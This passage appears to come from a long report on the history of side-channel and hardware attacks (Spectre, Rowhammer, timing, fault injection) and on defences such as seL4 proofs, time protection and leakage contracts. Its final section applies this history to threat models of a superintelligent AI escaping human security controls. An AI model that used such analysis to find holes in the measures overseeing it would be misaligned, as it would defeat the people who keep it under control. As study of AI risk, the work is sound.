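| Timing attacks on cryptography | Mid-1980s? | 1973, for deliberate leaks | 1995 | 2007, by console owners | 10 years? |
| Fault injection | Mid-1980s? | 1994? | 1996? | Mid-1990s?, by pay-television pirates | 11 years? |
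| Power analysis | Mid-1980s? | 1950s?, in secret | 1998 | None well documented | 13 years? |
| Cache spying | 2002? | 1995, for deliberate leaks | 2005 | None confirmed | 3 years? |
| Rowhammer | 2010 | 2012?, in patent applications | 2014 | None confirmed | 4 years |
| Meltdown and Spectre | 1995 | 2017, for Meltdown | 2018 | None confirmed | 22 years |

The starting dates are the least reliable part of the table. The cache row starts with Hyper-Threading, the feature that Percival attacked, but IBM was selling shared computers with caches by the end of the 1960s. Counting from those machines would lengthen the gap from 3 years to more than 35. The compiler row starts with a Lisp compiler written in Lisp at MIT. No single event marks the start of the three rows dated to the mid-1980s, when smart cards and commercial RSA products were coming into use.

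Using the dates given, the median latent period is about 12 years. In every row, someone had described at least part of the danger in writing before the first public demonstration. Nobody has counted the warnings from the same years about dangers that never materialized, so these cases don't establish that the designers were careless.

### How long ordinary bugs last

Researchers have much better data on ordinary bugs. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) studied 5,914 flaws in 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and OpenSSL. Each flaw was listed in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The study measured the time from the change that introduced a flaw to the change that fixed it.

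Other people had already traced 1,171 of the flaws to the code changes that introduced them. For the rest, Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated the date of the change from the project's revision history. They tested this method on the known cases, which had lasted 1,248 days on average, and its estimates averaged 117 days too long. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, so the method is useful only for large groups of flaws.

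The average flaw lasted 1,501 days, or just over four years, and the median was about three years. The averages ranged from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to almost nine in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Within the projects with the most data, the type of mistake had no measurable effect on how long a flaw lasted. The average age of the flaws that developers fixed rose by about 43 days a year, roughly matching the rise in the age of the code.

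The three-year median for ordinary bugs is a quarter of the median for the attack classes. Eight cases with uncertain dates can't support a precise comparison, but it is unsurprising that ordinary bugs are found sooner, because reviewers already know what kind of mistake to look for.

### How often two people find the same flaw

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart (2017) measured a different period, from when a private group found a flaw to when the flaw became public. The group, which finds flaws and writes exploits (programs that take advantage of them), gave Ablon and Bogart records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. All of the exploits used zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning flaws for which nobody had released a fix.

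For 127 exploits with suitable records, the average life was 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted 1.5 years or less, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. The flaws' full lives were longer, because they had been in the software for some time before the group found them. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that reliably predicted a long or short life.

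An agency that keeps a flaw secret so it can use it for spying risks someone else finding it. To estimate this risk, Ablon and Bogart imagined a stockpile whose owner checks it at regular intervals and discards the flaws that have become public. Outsiders had found and disclosed a median of 5.76 per cent of the stockpile over a year, and 0.87 per cent over 90 days.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got higher figures for rediscovery from public records. They counted a rediscovery when two parties reported the same flaw to the software's developers. They included only serious flaws, except in OpenSSL, where they also included moderate ones.

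| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the corrected figures. In July 2017, soon after the first version appeared, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted two mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get*. They had trusted labels in Chrome's bug database that marked reports as duplicates, but many of those reports came from Google's automatic testing system, and others came twice from the same person. They had also overstated what their figures implied about the NSA. The original summary suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the American government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They withdrew that claim and checked the Chrome duplicates by hand.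 The rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points.

The corrected figures can still be too low or too high. People have little reason to report a flaw after its fix is public, so the count misses later rediscoveries. Two teams found Heartbleed, the report's own standard example, within days of each other, but the count misses this too because OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. The count can also be inflated, because people sometimes use several names to collect a reward more than once.

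Part of the disagreement with RAND comes from how each team calculated its rate. RAND's survival analysis assumes a constant chance of discovery, and an average life of 6.9 years then implies that

1 − e<sup>−1/6.9</sup> ≈ 0.135,

or 13.5 per cent, of the flaws should become public within a year. That is more than twice RAND's own 5.76 per cent and close to Herr's total. The lower figure is a median of years that varied widely, and the stockpile behind it included flaws of uncertain status and flaws that had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code. The survival analysis left those out.

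The samples also differ. RAND's flaws came from specialists who wanted working attacks, whereas many of Herr's were probably easier to find. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for finding bugs, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9 per cent of its most serious flaws but 28.1 per cent of those rated one level less serious.

Some sellers doubt that exploits last as long as RAND reported. Logan Brown, the head of Exodus Intelligence, told Motherboard that in his experience they lasted about a year on average and three at most (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). RAND's data may explain the difference, because the few flaws that the group it studied had bought from outsiders lasted only about 1.4 years.

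Neither study directly answers the question behind the policy debate. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of secrecy worry most about rival agencies finding the same flaws and also keeping them secret, and those rediscoveries never enter a public database.

### Old bugs that AI found in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security review. An attacker could use the flaw to crash a machine remotely. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem.

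Anyone who finds thousands of flaws should expect a few to be this old. The distribution that Alexopoulos and colleagues fitted to their data implies that about 2 per cent of flaws survive for 16 years and about one in 700 for 27 years, though the fit is poor beyond about 14 years and both figures are probably too high. A company announcing a new model will naturally mention the oldest flaws first.

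The finds are still a useful test of human review. Both flaws were of familiar types, so reviewers could have recognised them without a new idea. The source code had always been public, and in OpenBSD's case skilled people had deliberately searched it for security problems. Their failure to find this flaw is evidence that even mistakes of a known kind can survive years of review.

Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, in which it gave selected organisations access to the model, but far fewer have so far been confirmed as dangers. According to *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), a half-yearly count by the security company VulnCheck, only 126 had led to published CVEs, and attackers were known to have exploited one.

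### Flaws missing from the data

Almost every figure so far has the same bias. A flaw enters the data only when somebody finds it, so the flaws that have lasted longest may be missing. Statisticians call an observation censored if it ends before the event being studied happens.

Suppose 100 flaws entered products ten years ago, and each has a constant chance of discovery, with an average wait of 22 years. By now, people would have found about 37 of them, after an average of 4.6 years. Someone who studied only those 37 would conclude that such flaws last less than five years on average, when the true average is 22.

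The correction is to count the waiting time of the undiscovered flaws as well. The 37 discovered flaws lasted about 170 years in total, and the other 63 have lasted 630 years so far. Dividing the total of 800 years by 37 discoveries gives about 22 years again. Ablon and Bogart could make this kind of correction because their source kept a list of flaws that nobody else had published. Nobody has a list of undiscovered attack classes, so the table at the start of this section cannot be corrected this way.

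Alexopoulos and colleagues had no list of undiscovered flaws either, and they could not observe a lifetime longer than the age of the code. In a ten-year-old project, every known flaw was found within ten years, though others may go undiscovered for longer.

The latent periods of recent technologies are especially misleading, because the table can only include flaws that have already been found. Rowhammer appears with a latent period of 4 years, but a flaw that takes 30 years to find in a technology introduced in 2010 cannot appear until 2040.

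### Would ten times the effort find them ten times sooner?

Suppose again that a flaw has the same chance of discovery every year and an expected wait of 22 years, about the time between the Pentium Pro and the announcement of Spectre. If ten times as many equally capable people search without repeating one another's work, the rate of discovery, about 4.5 per cent a year, rises tenfold and the expected wait falls to 2.2 years. The chance that someone finds the flaw within five years rises from 20 to 90 per cent.

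One observed wait is weak evidence of the true rate, though. Under the same assumption, a wait of 22 years is statistically compatible with an expected wait of anywhere from about 6 to 870 years.

The constant rate is a reasonable approximation for ordinary bugs. Ablon and Bogart thought it suited their data, and a similar curve very closely fitted 94 per cent of the lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured. A reviewer can find a missing length check today with knowledge that reviewers had twenty years ago.

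New attack classes are different because their discovery may need earlier results. Before anyone knew how to read another program's traces in a cache, someone who suspected speculative execution would have had trouble demonstrating a leak. If Percival's technique of 2005 was the missing piece, the first 10 years of the wait for Spectre went on the prerequisite and the next 12 on the search. Multiplying only the search by ten gives

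10 + 12/10 = 11.2 years,

instead of 2.2. If researchers really needed Flush+Reload, published in 2013, the answer is 18 + 4/10 = 18.4 years. A larger group might also have found the prerequisite sooner, so the true saving probably lies somewhere between these figures and the simple one.

Hackaday notes that the difference between a fast memory read and a slow one grew as chip makers moved caches closer to the processor. The signal that a Meltdown attacker has to measure was therefore easier to detect in 2017 than it would have been in 1995.

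If discovery becomes more likely as prerequisites accumulate, that would also explain why several people found Meltdown and Spectre within months of each other, after two decades in which nobody had publicly reported them. Alexopoulos and colleagues mention a milder version of this among ordinary bugs, where a new tool or a newly discovered class of bug can lead to a small burst of finds. In such cases, extra searchers help most once the prerequisites exist. Before then, developing a missing technique may save more time than searching for the final flaw.

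### Who has used these attacks

Spies used emanations, as the British did against the Egyptian and French embassies in London. Those operations became public only decades later.

Pirates adopted fault injection in the 1990s, when they began selling equipment that disturbed the power or clock of pay-television cards so that customers could watch without paying. The exact date of the first sale is uncertain. The business was large enough for broadcasters to fight it by sending signals that disabled altered cards. Some pirates then used these power or clock disturbances, known as glitches, to revive the cards.

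Game consoles were the next target. From 2011, owners of Microsoft's Xbox 360 could install a chip that made the processor accept unauthorised software by sending it a brief reset signal at the right moment. Team Xecuter later sold a glitching chip for the Nintendo Switch. In 2022 an American court sentenced Gary Bowser, a member of the group, to 40 months in prison.

Xbox 360 owners also used a timing attack, in 2007, to reinstall old system software that had a known flaw. The console compared a 16-byte security code one byte at a time and stopped at the first wrong byte, so a device that timed the reply needed at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸. It is debatable whether this use was malicious, since many of the owners only wanted to run their own programs.

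Attackers have often corrupted the tools that build software, but nobody has confirmed a harmful attack with a self-copying back door in a compiler.

No one has confirmed malicious use of Rowhammer, Meltdown or Spectre. The closest evidence for Spectre came in 2021, when the researcher Julien Voisin found working exploits for Linux and Windows that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files. The exploits came from a commercial toolkit for testing security, so they show that a usable attack was in circulation but not that anyone used it maliciously.

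### Why Spectre and Rowhammer have no confirmed victims

The simplest explanation is that attackers have easier methods. Ablon and Bogart found that writing a working exploit for a newly found flaw took a median of 22 days, and they thought any serious attacker could probably get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. An attacker who can take over a whole computer with an ordinary bug has little reason to read its memory at a few bytes a second.

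Attackers ignore most ordinary bugs too. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that attackers used 422 of more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted 495 flaws with their first evidence of exploitation, equal to 1.4 per cent of the number published, compared with 1.9 per cent a year earlier. The rate for flaws found with AI tools was almost the same, at 14 out of 1,061. (The full-year figure for 2025 and the half-year figure for 2026 aren't quite comparable, since the second may include flaws from earlier years.)

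The low rate at which attackers exploit published flaws explains only part of why no attacks are known to have used any of a few dozen variants of Spectre and Rowhammer. If every published flaw had a 1.4 per cent chance of exploitation, there would be about an even chance that attackers had used none of a group of 50. But most CVEs concern software that few people use, whereas Spectre affected nearly every modern computer, so one would expect attackers to take more interest in it than in an average flaw.

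The attacks that people did use support the same explanation. The pirates could not break the encryption on a pay-television card, and the British could not break the French embassy's cipher, so they turned to glitches and stray signals. Most computers, by contrast, can still be attacked by ordinary methods.

Another possibility is that attackers use Spectre without anyone noticing. Reading memory through a cache changes no files and normally leaves no log entry, so such attacks could be missing from lists of exploited flaws, which depend on somebody finding evidence. The sound attack on the Egyptian embassy stayed secret for 31 years. Ordinary criminals would find it harder to hide, because they attack many victims, reuse their tools and tend to leave copies of them that investigators can examine.

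The mitigations probably also helped, particularly against Meltdown, since the major operating systems had fixes available within days of the announcement or sooner. But they cannot be the whole explanation. Years after the first Rowhammer defences, Blacksmith flipped bits in all 40 of the DDR4 modules its developers tested, and many such modules are still in use. If working mitigations were the main reason for the lack of known attacks, someone should have attacked machines with these modules by now.

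## Defences that do not depend on naming the attack in advance

Most of the defences in this history counter a particular attack. Retpolines protect jumps whose destination the processor has to guess, and target row refresh protects the neighbours of memory rows that a program opens unusually often. Other defences remove something that a whole group of attacks relies on, so they also stop attacks nobody has described. For example, running two programs on separate computers prevents them from spying on each other through a shared cache, or through a part of the processor that no researcher has examined yet.

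### What the seL4 proofs assume

The proofs of the seL4 microkernel apply to any sequence of requests a program might make, so they don't depend on guessing what an attacker will try. They show that the kernel follows its specification and can stop one program from reading or altering another's data. On some processors, an automatic tool also checks the compiled kernel against its source code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. If a compiler inserted a back door into the kernel, as in Thompson's attack, that check should fail.

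seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users still have to trust. This includes about 340 lines of hand-written processor instructions on Arm machines and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Devices that write directly to memory must behave, and the hardware must work as the model predicts. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can flow, and the developers add: "We know this not to be the case."

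Spectre and Meltdown exploit that last assumption. The proofs of correctness and integrity still hold on a vulnerable processor, because neither attack makes the kernel calculate a wrong result. Rowhammer is worse because it changes memory that the proofs assume stays as the kernel left it, so all of the guarantees fail, including correctness.

### Time protection

seL4's developers have since tried to prove that programs cannot leak information through timing either. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, start from the fact that programs slow each other down by competing for shared hardware. An operating system can prevent the resulting leaks by dividing each shared part between programs, or by resetting it before the next program runs. They call this time protection. It separates domains, which are groups of programs that may share information freely:

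1. The kernel divides the large caches. A page's physical address determines which part of the cache can hold it, so the kernel gives each domain pages that use different parts.
2. Each domain gets its own copy of the kernel, because even shared code leaves traces in a cache.
3. When the processor switches domains, the kernel resets the small caches, branch predictors and other internal state of the core.
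4. The kernel waits until a fixed time before it starts the next domain. Resetting takes longer if the last domain left more data to write back, so without the wait, the delay itself would leak information.

The proof doesn't require knowing how long an instruction takes. If *s* is the internal state that affects timing, the time is *f*(*s*) for some unknown function *f*, and it is enough to prove that *s* does not depend on what the other domain did. The hardware must provide reliable ways to divide or reset all the state that affects timing.

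Covering everything still requires a list of the processor's parts, but a designer can complete that list without imagining an attacker. Researchers at ETH Zurich added an instruction, fence.t, to an open-source RISC-V processor. It resets every register in the core except those the instruction set describes, so nobody has to judge which ones are dangerous.

Time protection could have blocked some Spectre attacks before anyone knew about them. In the talk *Time Protection*, Heiser (2020) describes speculation as an "unknown unknown" until recently, but timing channels as a "known unknown" for decades. Spectre needs a channel to send out the data it reads, and closing the timing channels between two domains keeps that data from passing between them, however it was read. This would not protect one web page from another in the same domain. Time protection alone would also not stop Meltdown,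 because there a single program both leaves the trace in the cache and reads it.

*No Security Without Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and Heiser, 2018) found that mainstream processors did not meet the requirements for full time protection. According to *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026), software could not reset or switch off some of the internal state on the x86 and Arm chips that the group tested.

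The RISC-V version does better. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), Buckley, Sison and colleagues first let two domains share a kernel and measured a channel that carried 0.0096 bits per observation, enough to leak a 256-bit key in about 27,000 observations. When they gave each domain its own kernel, they could no longer distinguish the signal from measurement error.

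They also proved that a kernel enforces time protection if it touches only the memory the model predicts and the hardware meets the stated requirements. While preparing the proof, they found that an earlier countermeasure was unsound. It loaded shared kernel data into the cache at every switch to leave the cache in a known state, but the resulting state depends on undocumented rules about which data the cache evicts. *Where are we with time protection?* (Sison, September 2026) described the effort to extend the proof to seL4's C code as ongoing.

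The 2023 proof covers a single core and excludes power, heat, radio and sound. Hertzbleed makes this exclusion harder to maintain, because power use can change a processor's frequency and therefore its timing. A kernel cannot reset a chip's temperature, but it could hold the frequency constant, which would make the machine slower.

### Contracts between hardware and software

A leakage contract is a written promise about what a processor may reveal. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the example of a simple processor that takes 32 cycles to divide, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. The processor's contract could state that every division leaks the divisor. Programmers would then know not to divide by a secret, even if they didn't know why division leaks it.

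Let *P* be a program, *D* and *D*′ two sets of data, and *C* the processor's internal state at the start. The processor keeps its contract if, in every case,

Contract(*P*, *D*) = Contract(*P*, *D*′) implies Attack(*P*, *D*, *C*) = Attack(*P*, *D*′, *C*).

A processor's contract specifies what it may leak during a run. If the contract allows the same leaks in two runs, the attacker's measurements must not distinguish them. Suppose a simple processor takes 1 cycle to divide by 1 and 32 cycles to divide by 7. It would break a contract that allowed no leaks, because an attacker could tell the two divisions apart by timing them. This requirement doesn't mention caches or speculation, so it also rules out leaks through mechanisms that nobody has discovered.

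Programmers who write constant-time code already rely on an informal contract of this kind, and the prefetcher that GoFetch exploited broke it. Apple had not promised to keep it, and Reineke notes that chip makers do not publish enough detail for programmers to guarantee security. Arm and Intel publish some of this detail, listing instructions whose timing does not depend on their data when a program selects a special mode.

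Researchers can test a processor against a contract that specifies what it may leak, without knowing how the processor works inside. *Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) generates short random programs and runs each one with many inputs. It reports a violation when two inputs that the contract treats as identical leave different traces in the cache. With a strict contract that allowed no leaks from speculation, the tool found a form of Spectre on a patched Intel processor in a few minutes. The researchers then relaxed the contract to permit that leak and searched again. The tool found four known kinds of leak in under two hours on average on an ordinary desktop computer.

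Comparing the tool's results with the more than two decades in which Spectre went unreported overstates the tool's ability, because by 2021 its developers knew to measure the cache and to favour instruction patterns likely to cause speculation. The tool also found new variants, however, and showed that a processor can change the cache before a write to memory is final, contrary to an assumption behind some proposed defences.

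*Hide and Seek with Spectres* (2023) made the search more efficient, and *AMuLeT* (2025) applied the method to simulated processors, so designers can test a defence before the chip exists. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) extended the method to the barriers between programs, kernels and virtual machines. For that paper, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues ran almost 30 million programs on six Intel and AMD processors over a total of 88 machine-days. The tool found all six known types of leak that the tests could reveal, plus four new ones, with only two false alarms.

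Two of the new leaks were serious. One let a virtual machine read data that another had left in the cache, and the other exposed any of roughly the last 32 values the kernel had written. AMD disclosed them as the Transient Scheduler Attacks that SKYFALL later built on. The remaining two revealed little of value, but they contradicted AMD's claim in a white paper that its processors were immune to leaks of that type. The tool also showed that a Linux patch for another flaw had no effect. Linux developers had nearly adopted that patch before reviewers objected.

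Random testing can't establish that a processor has no leaks. When the researchers repeated the successful searches with different random programs, the tool missed the leak 4 per cent of the time. They did not test programs that replace their own code or attacks on branch predictors, and the 2026 attacks TONTOU and Branch Target Reuse came from those areas. A tool that measures only the cache would also miss Hertzbleed.

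A proof could cover every program, and *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor design satisfies its contract. The method requires access to the design, which commercial chip makers rarely give. *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs* (2026) instead derives a contract from a closed chip's behaviour.

### Leakage-resilient cryptography and masking

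Cryptographers have also tried to design methods that stay secure while leaking. In 2004 Silvio Micali and Leonid Reyzin proposed five axioms about physical leakage:

- Only computation leaks, so data that a device is merely storing is safe.
- The same computation can leak differently on different devices.
- What leaks depends on the measurement the attacker chooses.
- Leakage is local, so it depends on the part that is working and not on the rest of the device.
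- Whatever leaks is something an attacker could efficiently calculate from the device's internal state.

In 2008 Stefan Dziembowski and Krzysztof Pietrzak designed a cipher that is provably secure if each step leaks no more than a fixed number of bits. The attacker may choose which bits, and the proof holds whether they leak through sound, power consumption or a signal nobody has discovered. The cipher keeps changing its secret state, so old leaks soon stop being useful. If each step leaked 10 bits, a thousand steps would leak 10,000, far more than the length of the key, but the attacker still couldn't predict the next output.

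Real devices don't obviously satisfy either assumption. Also in 2008, Alex Halderman and colleagues recovered keys from computer memory after the power had been switched off, although the memory was not computing anything. François-Xavier Standaert and others objected that engineers have no good way to check the bound on leakage. One power trace contains thousands of readings, and it is hard to tell how many useful bits they contain in total. The proofs also cover attackers who can calculate almost anything from the internal state, which no probe can do, so designers may add protection they don't need.

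Masking is more widely used. To hide a secret bit *b*, the device picks a random bit *r* and stores two shares, *r* and *b* ⊕ *r*. The two shares are equal if *b* is 0 and different if *b* is 1. Each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so an attacker has to combine measurements of both to learn *b*.

Noise makes this difficult. Suppose each share shifts a reading up or down by *δ*, and random noise has a standard deviation of *σ*. An attacker who multiplies the readings of *d* shares needs a number of traces roughly proportional to

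(1 + *σ*²/*δ*²)<sup>*d*</sup> − 1.

On the smart card that Kocher and colleagues measured, the two averages were 5 units apart, so *δ* was 2.5, and *σ* was about 10. The expression gives 16 for an unmasked bit, 288 for two shares and 4,912 for three. Each extra share makes the attack about 17 times as long. With no noise, the attacker could read every share, and masking would achieve nothing.

The calculation assumes that the shares leak separately. If a processor overwrites one share with the other in a register, its power use may depend on whether the bit changed. The bit changes exactly when the shares differ, which is when the secret is 1. A program can therefore have a correct masking proof and still leak on a real chip, much as constant-time source code can leak after compilation.

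### Separate machines, air gaps and one-way links

Giving each user a separate computer is simpler than controlling shared hardware. It protects them from other users who exploit Rowhammer, a shared cache or speculative execution, and from any similar attack still undiscovered. An attacker can still send the computer messages and time its replies, unless the owner also disconnects it from every network, creating what engineers call an air gap.

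An air gap doesn't block emanations. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have shown many ways for malicious software to send data out of a disconnected computer:

| Signal | Published | Highest reported rate | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, to a computer beside it | 2015 | 8 bits an hour | 32 hours |
| Fan noise | 2016 | 900 bits an hour | 17 minutes |
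| Disk activity light | 2017 | 4,000 bits a second | 0.06 seconds |
| Radio waves from memory | 2024 | 1,000 bits a second | 0.3 seconds |

To use a covert channel such as fan noise, an attacker must first get software onto the isolated machine and put a receiver nearby. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malicious tools built to attack air-gapped networks and found that all of them used USB drives. People with isolated computers still need to move files, and for most of them a colleague carrying a USB drive is a bigger risk than fan noise.

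A one-way link, or data diode, makes some transfers safer. It can be an optical fibre with only a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so nothing can travel backwards along the fibre. The sender gets no confirmation that data arrived, so it has to repeat the data or add error correction.

Software on a shared processor cannot easily enforce a one-way flow of information. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes a case in which one domain writes to a page of memory that another may only read. Reading the page changes the cache, and the writer can detect the change by timing its own accesses, so information flows back to the writer even though the reader never wrote anything. Copying the data between separate pages is slow, and reserving part of the cache for it wastes space, so the seL4 group now uses a RISC-V cache that can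 reset selected parts.

### Margins, diversity and replacement

Designers can also make a system stronger than known attacks require. DES has 16 rounds, and its designers apparently did not plan for linear cryptanalysis. Matsui's first version of that attack needed about 2²¹ known messages to break 8 rounds and 2⁴⁷, about 67 million times as many, to break all 16.

A security margin against one attack doesn't help against another that bypasses it. Lengthening an AES key from 128 to 256 bits squares the number of possible keys, but an attacker using power analysis finds the key one byte at a time, so the number of guesses needed only doubles, from 4,096 to 8,192. Similarly, some software defences rely on wrong guesses crashing the program, which makes repeated guessing impractical. Computer Architecture Today describes how the PACMAN attack on Apple's M1 avoided these crashes by testing guesses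 speculatively.

Using two algorithms together can protect data if one fails. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE in web connections alongside an elliptic curve, so an eavesdropper had to break both. After mathematicians broke SIKE in 2022, the curve still protected any recorded traffic. Many connections now combine a curve with ML-KEM. If the December 2026 suspicions about 256-bit curves are right, only ML-KEM now protects these connections.

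Independent implementations provide less diversity than independent algorithms. *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors* (2025) tested three commercial processor cores and found that 65.9 per cent of the vulnerabilities it looked for were present in all three. Brumley explains that separate cryptographic libraries can share a leak without sharing code, because they follow the same standard.

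Regular replacement limits the damage even if nobody notices an attack. Changing a 256-bit key every 12 hours would leave at least 160 bits unknown to an attacker using the heat channel. The owner would have to change the key every few seconds to defend against TONTOU. Pay-television companies kept their secrets on cheap cards, so they could replace a broken design without replacing every receiver. Most computers offer no similar way to replace a flawed processor. A new key also does not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

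Some defences have stopped attacks that were unknown when designers chose them. Blinding, which Kocher recommended against timing attacks in 1996, also stopped the acoustic attack on GnuPG. Code that followed the strict constant-time rules of 2005 was safe from CacheBleed eleven years later. The integrity check in early SGX processors, meant to catch tampering with memory, also detects changes caused by Rowhammer. It then locks up the memory controller, which still lets an attacker crash the whole machine. Gruss instead proposes a check that detects any number of changed bits and then searches for the original data, so an attack slows the computer without making it insecure.

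These examples are easier to find than safety margins that were never needed. Still, each defence enforced a general rule, such as keeping secrets out of memory addresses, and did not depend on predicting how an attacker might exploit a violation.

### What it costs to remove an assumption

| Defence | Effect | What it still assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculation barrier after every check | Adds to the list | Attackers will not use another kind of prediction | 62 per cent fewer requests on one large server |
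| Proof of a kernel | Removes assumptions about software | The hardware matches the model | Over a million lines of proof for seL4 |
| Time protection | Removes assumptions about what other domains do | The kernel can divide or reset all state that affects timing | New hardware, less flexible use of memory, and no sharing of a core by two domains at once |
| Leakage contract | Replaces unstated assumptions with a written promise | The chip keeps the promise, and the promise covers what attackers can measure | Limits on future speed improvements |
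| Masking | Removes the need to hide every signal | Shares leak separately and with noise | Some operations take work proportional to the square of the number of shares |
| Separate machines | Removes shared hardware | Nobody carries malicious software across, and signals do not reach a receiver | More equipment and slower transfers |
| Two algorithms together | Removes reliance on either one | At least one is secure | Slightly more data and calculation |
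| Regular replacement | Limits the damage | The attacker is slower than the schedule | Spare parts, staff and interruptions |

Time protection needs little extra hardware. Buckley and colleagues report that fence.t added 0.4 per cent to the processor's area and took no longer than resetting the innermost data cache alone. Persuading manufacturers to include it is harder. Proofs also have less visible drawbacks. Murray and van Oorschot point out in *BP* that developers may change software to make it easier to prove, and that a proof can restrict how customers use the product.

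Tools that check software for speculative leaks still have to be updated for each new kind of speculation. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) argues that such tools must be easy to extend because researchers keep discovering new kinds, and some leaks appear only when two kinds interact. But developers can run these tools and install the resulting patches on existing computers, whereas time protection needs processors that mainstream manufacturers don't yet sell.

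## What the record implies for defences against a far more inventive adversary

People found almost every attack in this history, often in small groups with little money. Van Eck's additions to a television cost about $15, and Fogh worked on Meltdown in his spare time. A much more inventive adversary might find holes in defences that now look sound. Writers who worry about this usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms the best people at almost every intellectual task. Their argument from the history of security has four premises and a conclusion:

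1. Competent designers built systems that met their own threat models.
2. The attacks that succeeded used a fact outside the threat model.
3. Threat models of complex systems are still incomplete.
4. A more capable searcher finds more of the missing facts, and finds them sooner.
5. Defences that only people have tested therefore probably have holes that a superintelligent adversary could find.

### Advocates and optimists

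Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, set out much of this reasoning in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). This fictional dialogue between a philanthropist and a security professional uses a file of passwords as an example. Someone with ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading the file and adds a barrier around it. Someone with a security mindset stores only a hash of each password, so the system depends much less on the assumption that the file stays secret, and the designer doesn't have to imagine how a thief would get in.

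The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, covers systems so new that their designers have to invent good practice instead of looking it up. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, apply the lesson to superintelligence. They compare controlling it to computer security, where an intelligent opponent can deliberately cause dangerous cases that hardly ever occur by accident. Rowhammer is a good example of such a case.

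Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is more hopeful. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration: speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Two years later he criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI can defeat humanity, for letting the leading AI improve rapidly while everyone else's defences hardly change. Schneier on Security likewise points out that AI is getting better at patching flaws as well as finding them.

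Buterin's hope is most plausible for software, because a defender who finds a flaw first can send out a patch within days. Chips, such as the DDR5 modules vulnerable to Rowhammer, take much longer to replace. If discoveries come ten times faster but replacement doesn't speed up, the number of known but unfixed hardware flaws will grow, even if defenders find every flaw first.

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose that AI should produce software and hardware together with proofs of safety. No adversary, however clever, can do what a valid proof shows to be impossible. Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but a small, simple program can check it, so people need not trust the AI that found it.

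Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world also needs an accurate model and accurate measurements. Dickson thinks the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model in enough detail. A device that left the factory with a proof would still need inspecting, because someone could alter it afterwards.

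seL4 supports Dickson, because its proof remained valid while Spectre leaked data from the hardware underneath. But his objection is stronger for living organisms than for computers, because engineers can design a computer to match a simple model. The work on time protection did this for one kind of leak. Proofs can therefore rule out large parts of what an adversary would search, but they don't cover the physical device or the people around it.

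### How well the first three premises hold

Systems usually withstood the attacks their designers had anticipated. The random tape in Bell's mixer was unbreakable, and the published mathematics of RSA still holds against ordinary computers. The exceptions include the Signal Corps' safety zone and the Intel command that failed to clear some predictions. An adversary can exploit mistakes like these as easily as gaps in the threat model.

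This history includes only attacks that used a fact outside the model, so it can't show how common such attacks are. It does show that they have occurred in technologies as different as relays, compilers and memory chips. The missing facts were seldom complete secrets, since every attack class in the earlier table of latent periods had a written warning before its first public demonstration. An adversary that read all such warnings and took them seriously would have had a long head start without needing any new ideas.

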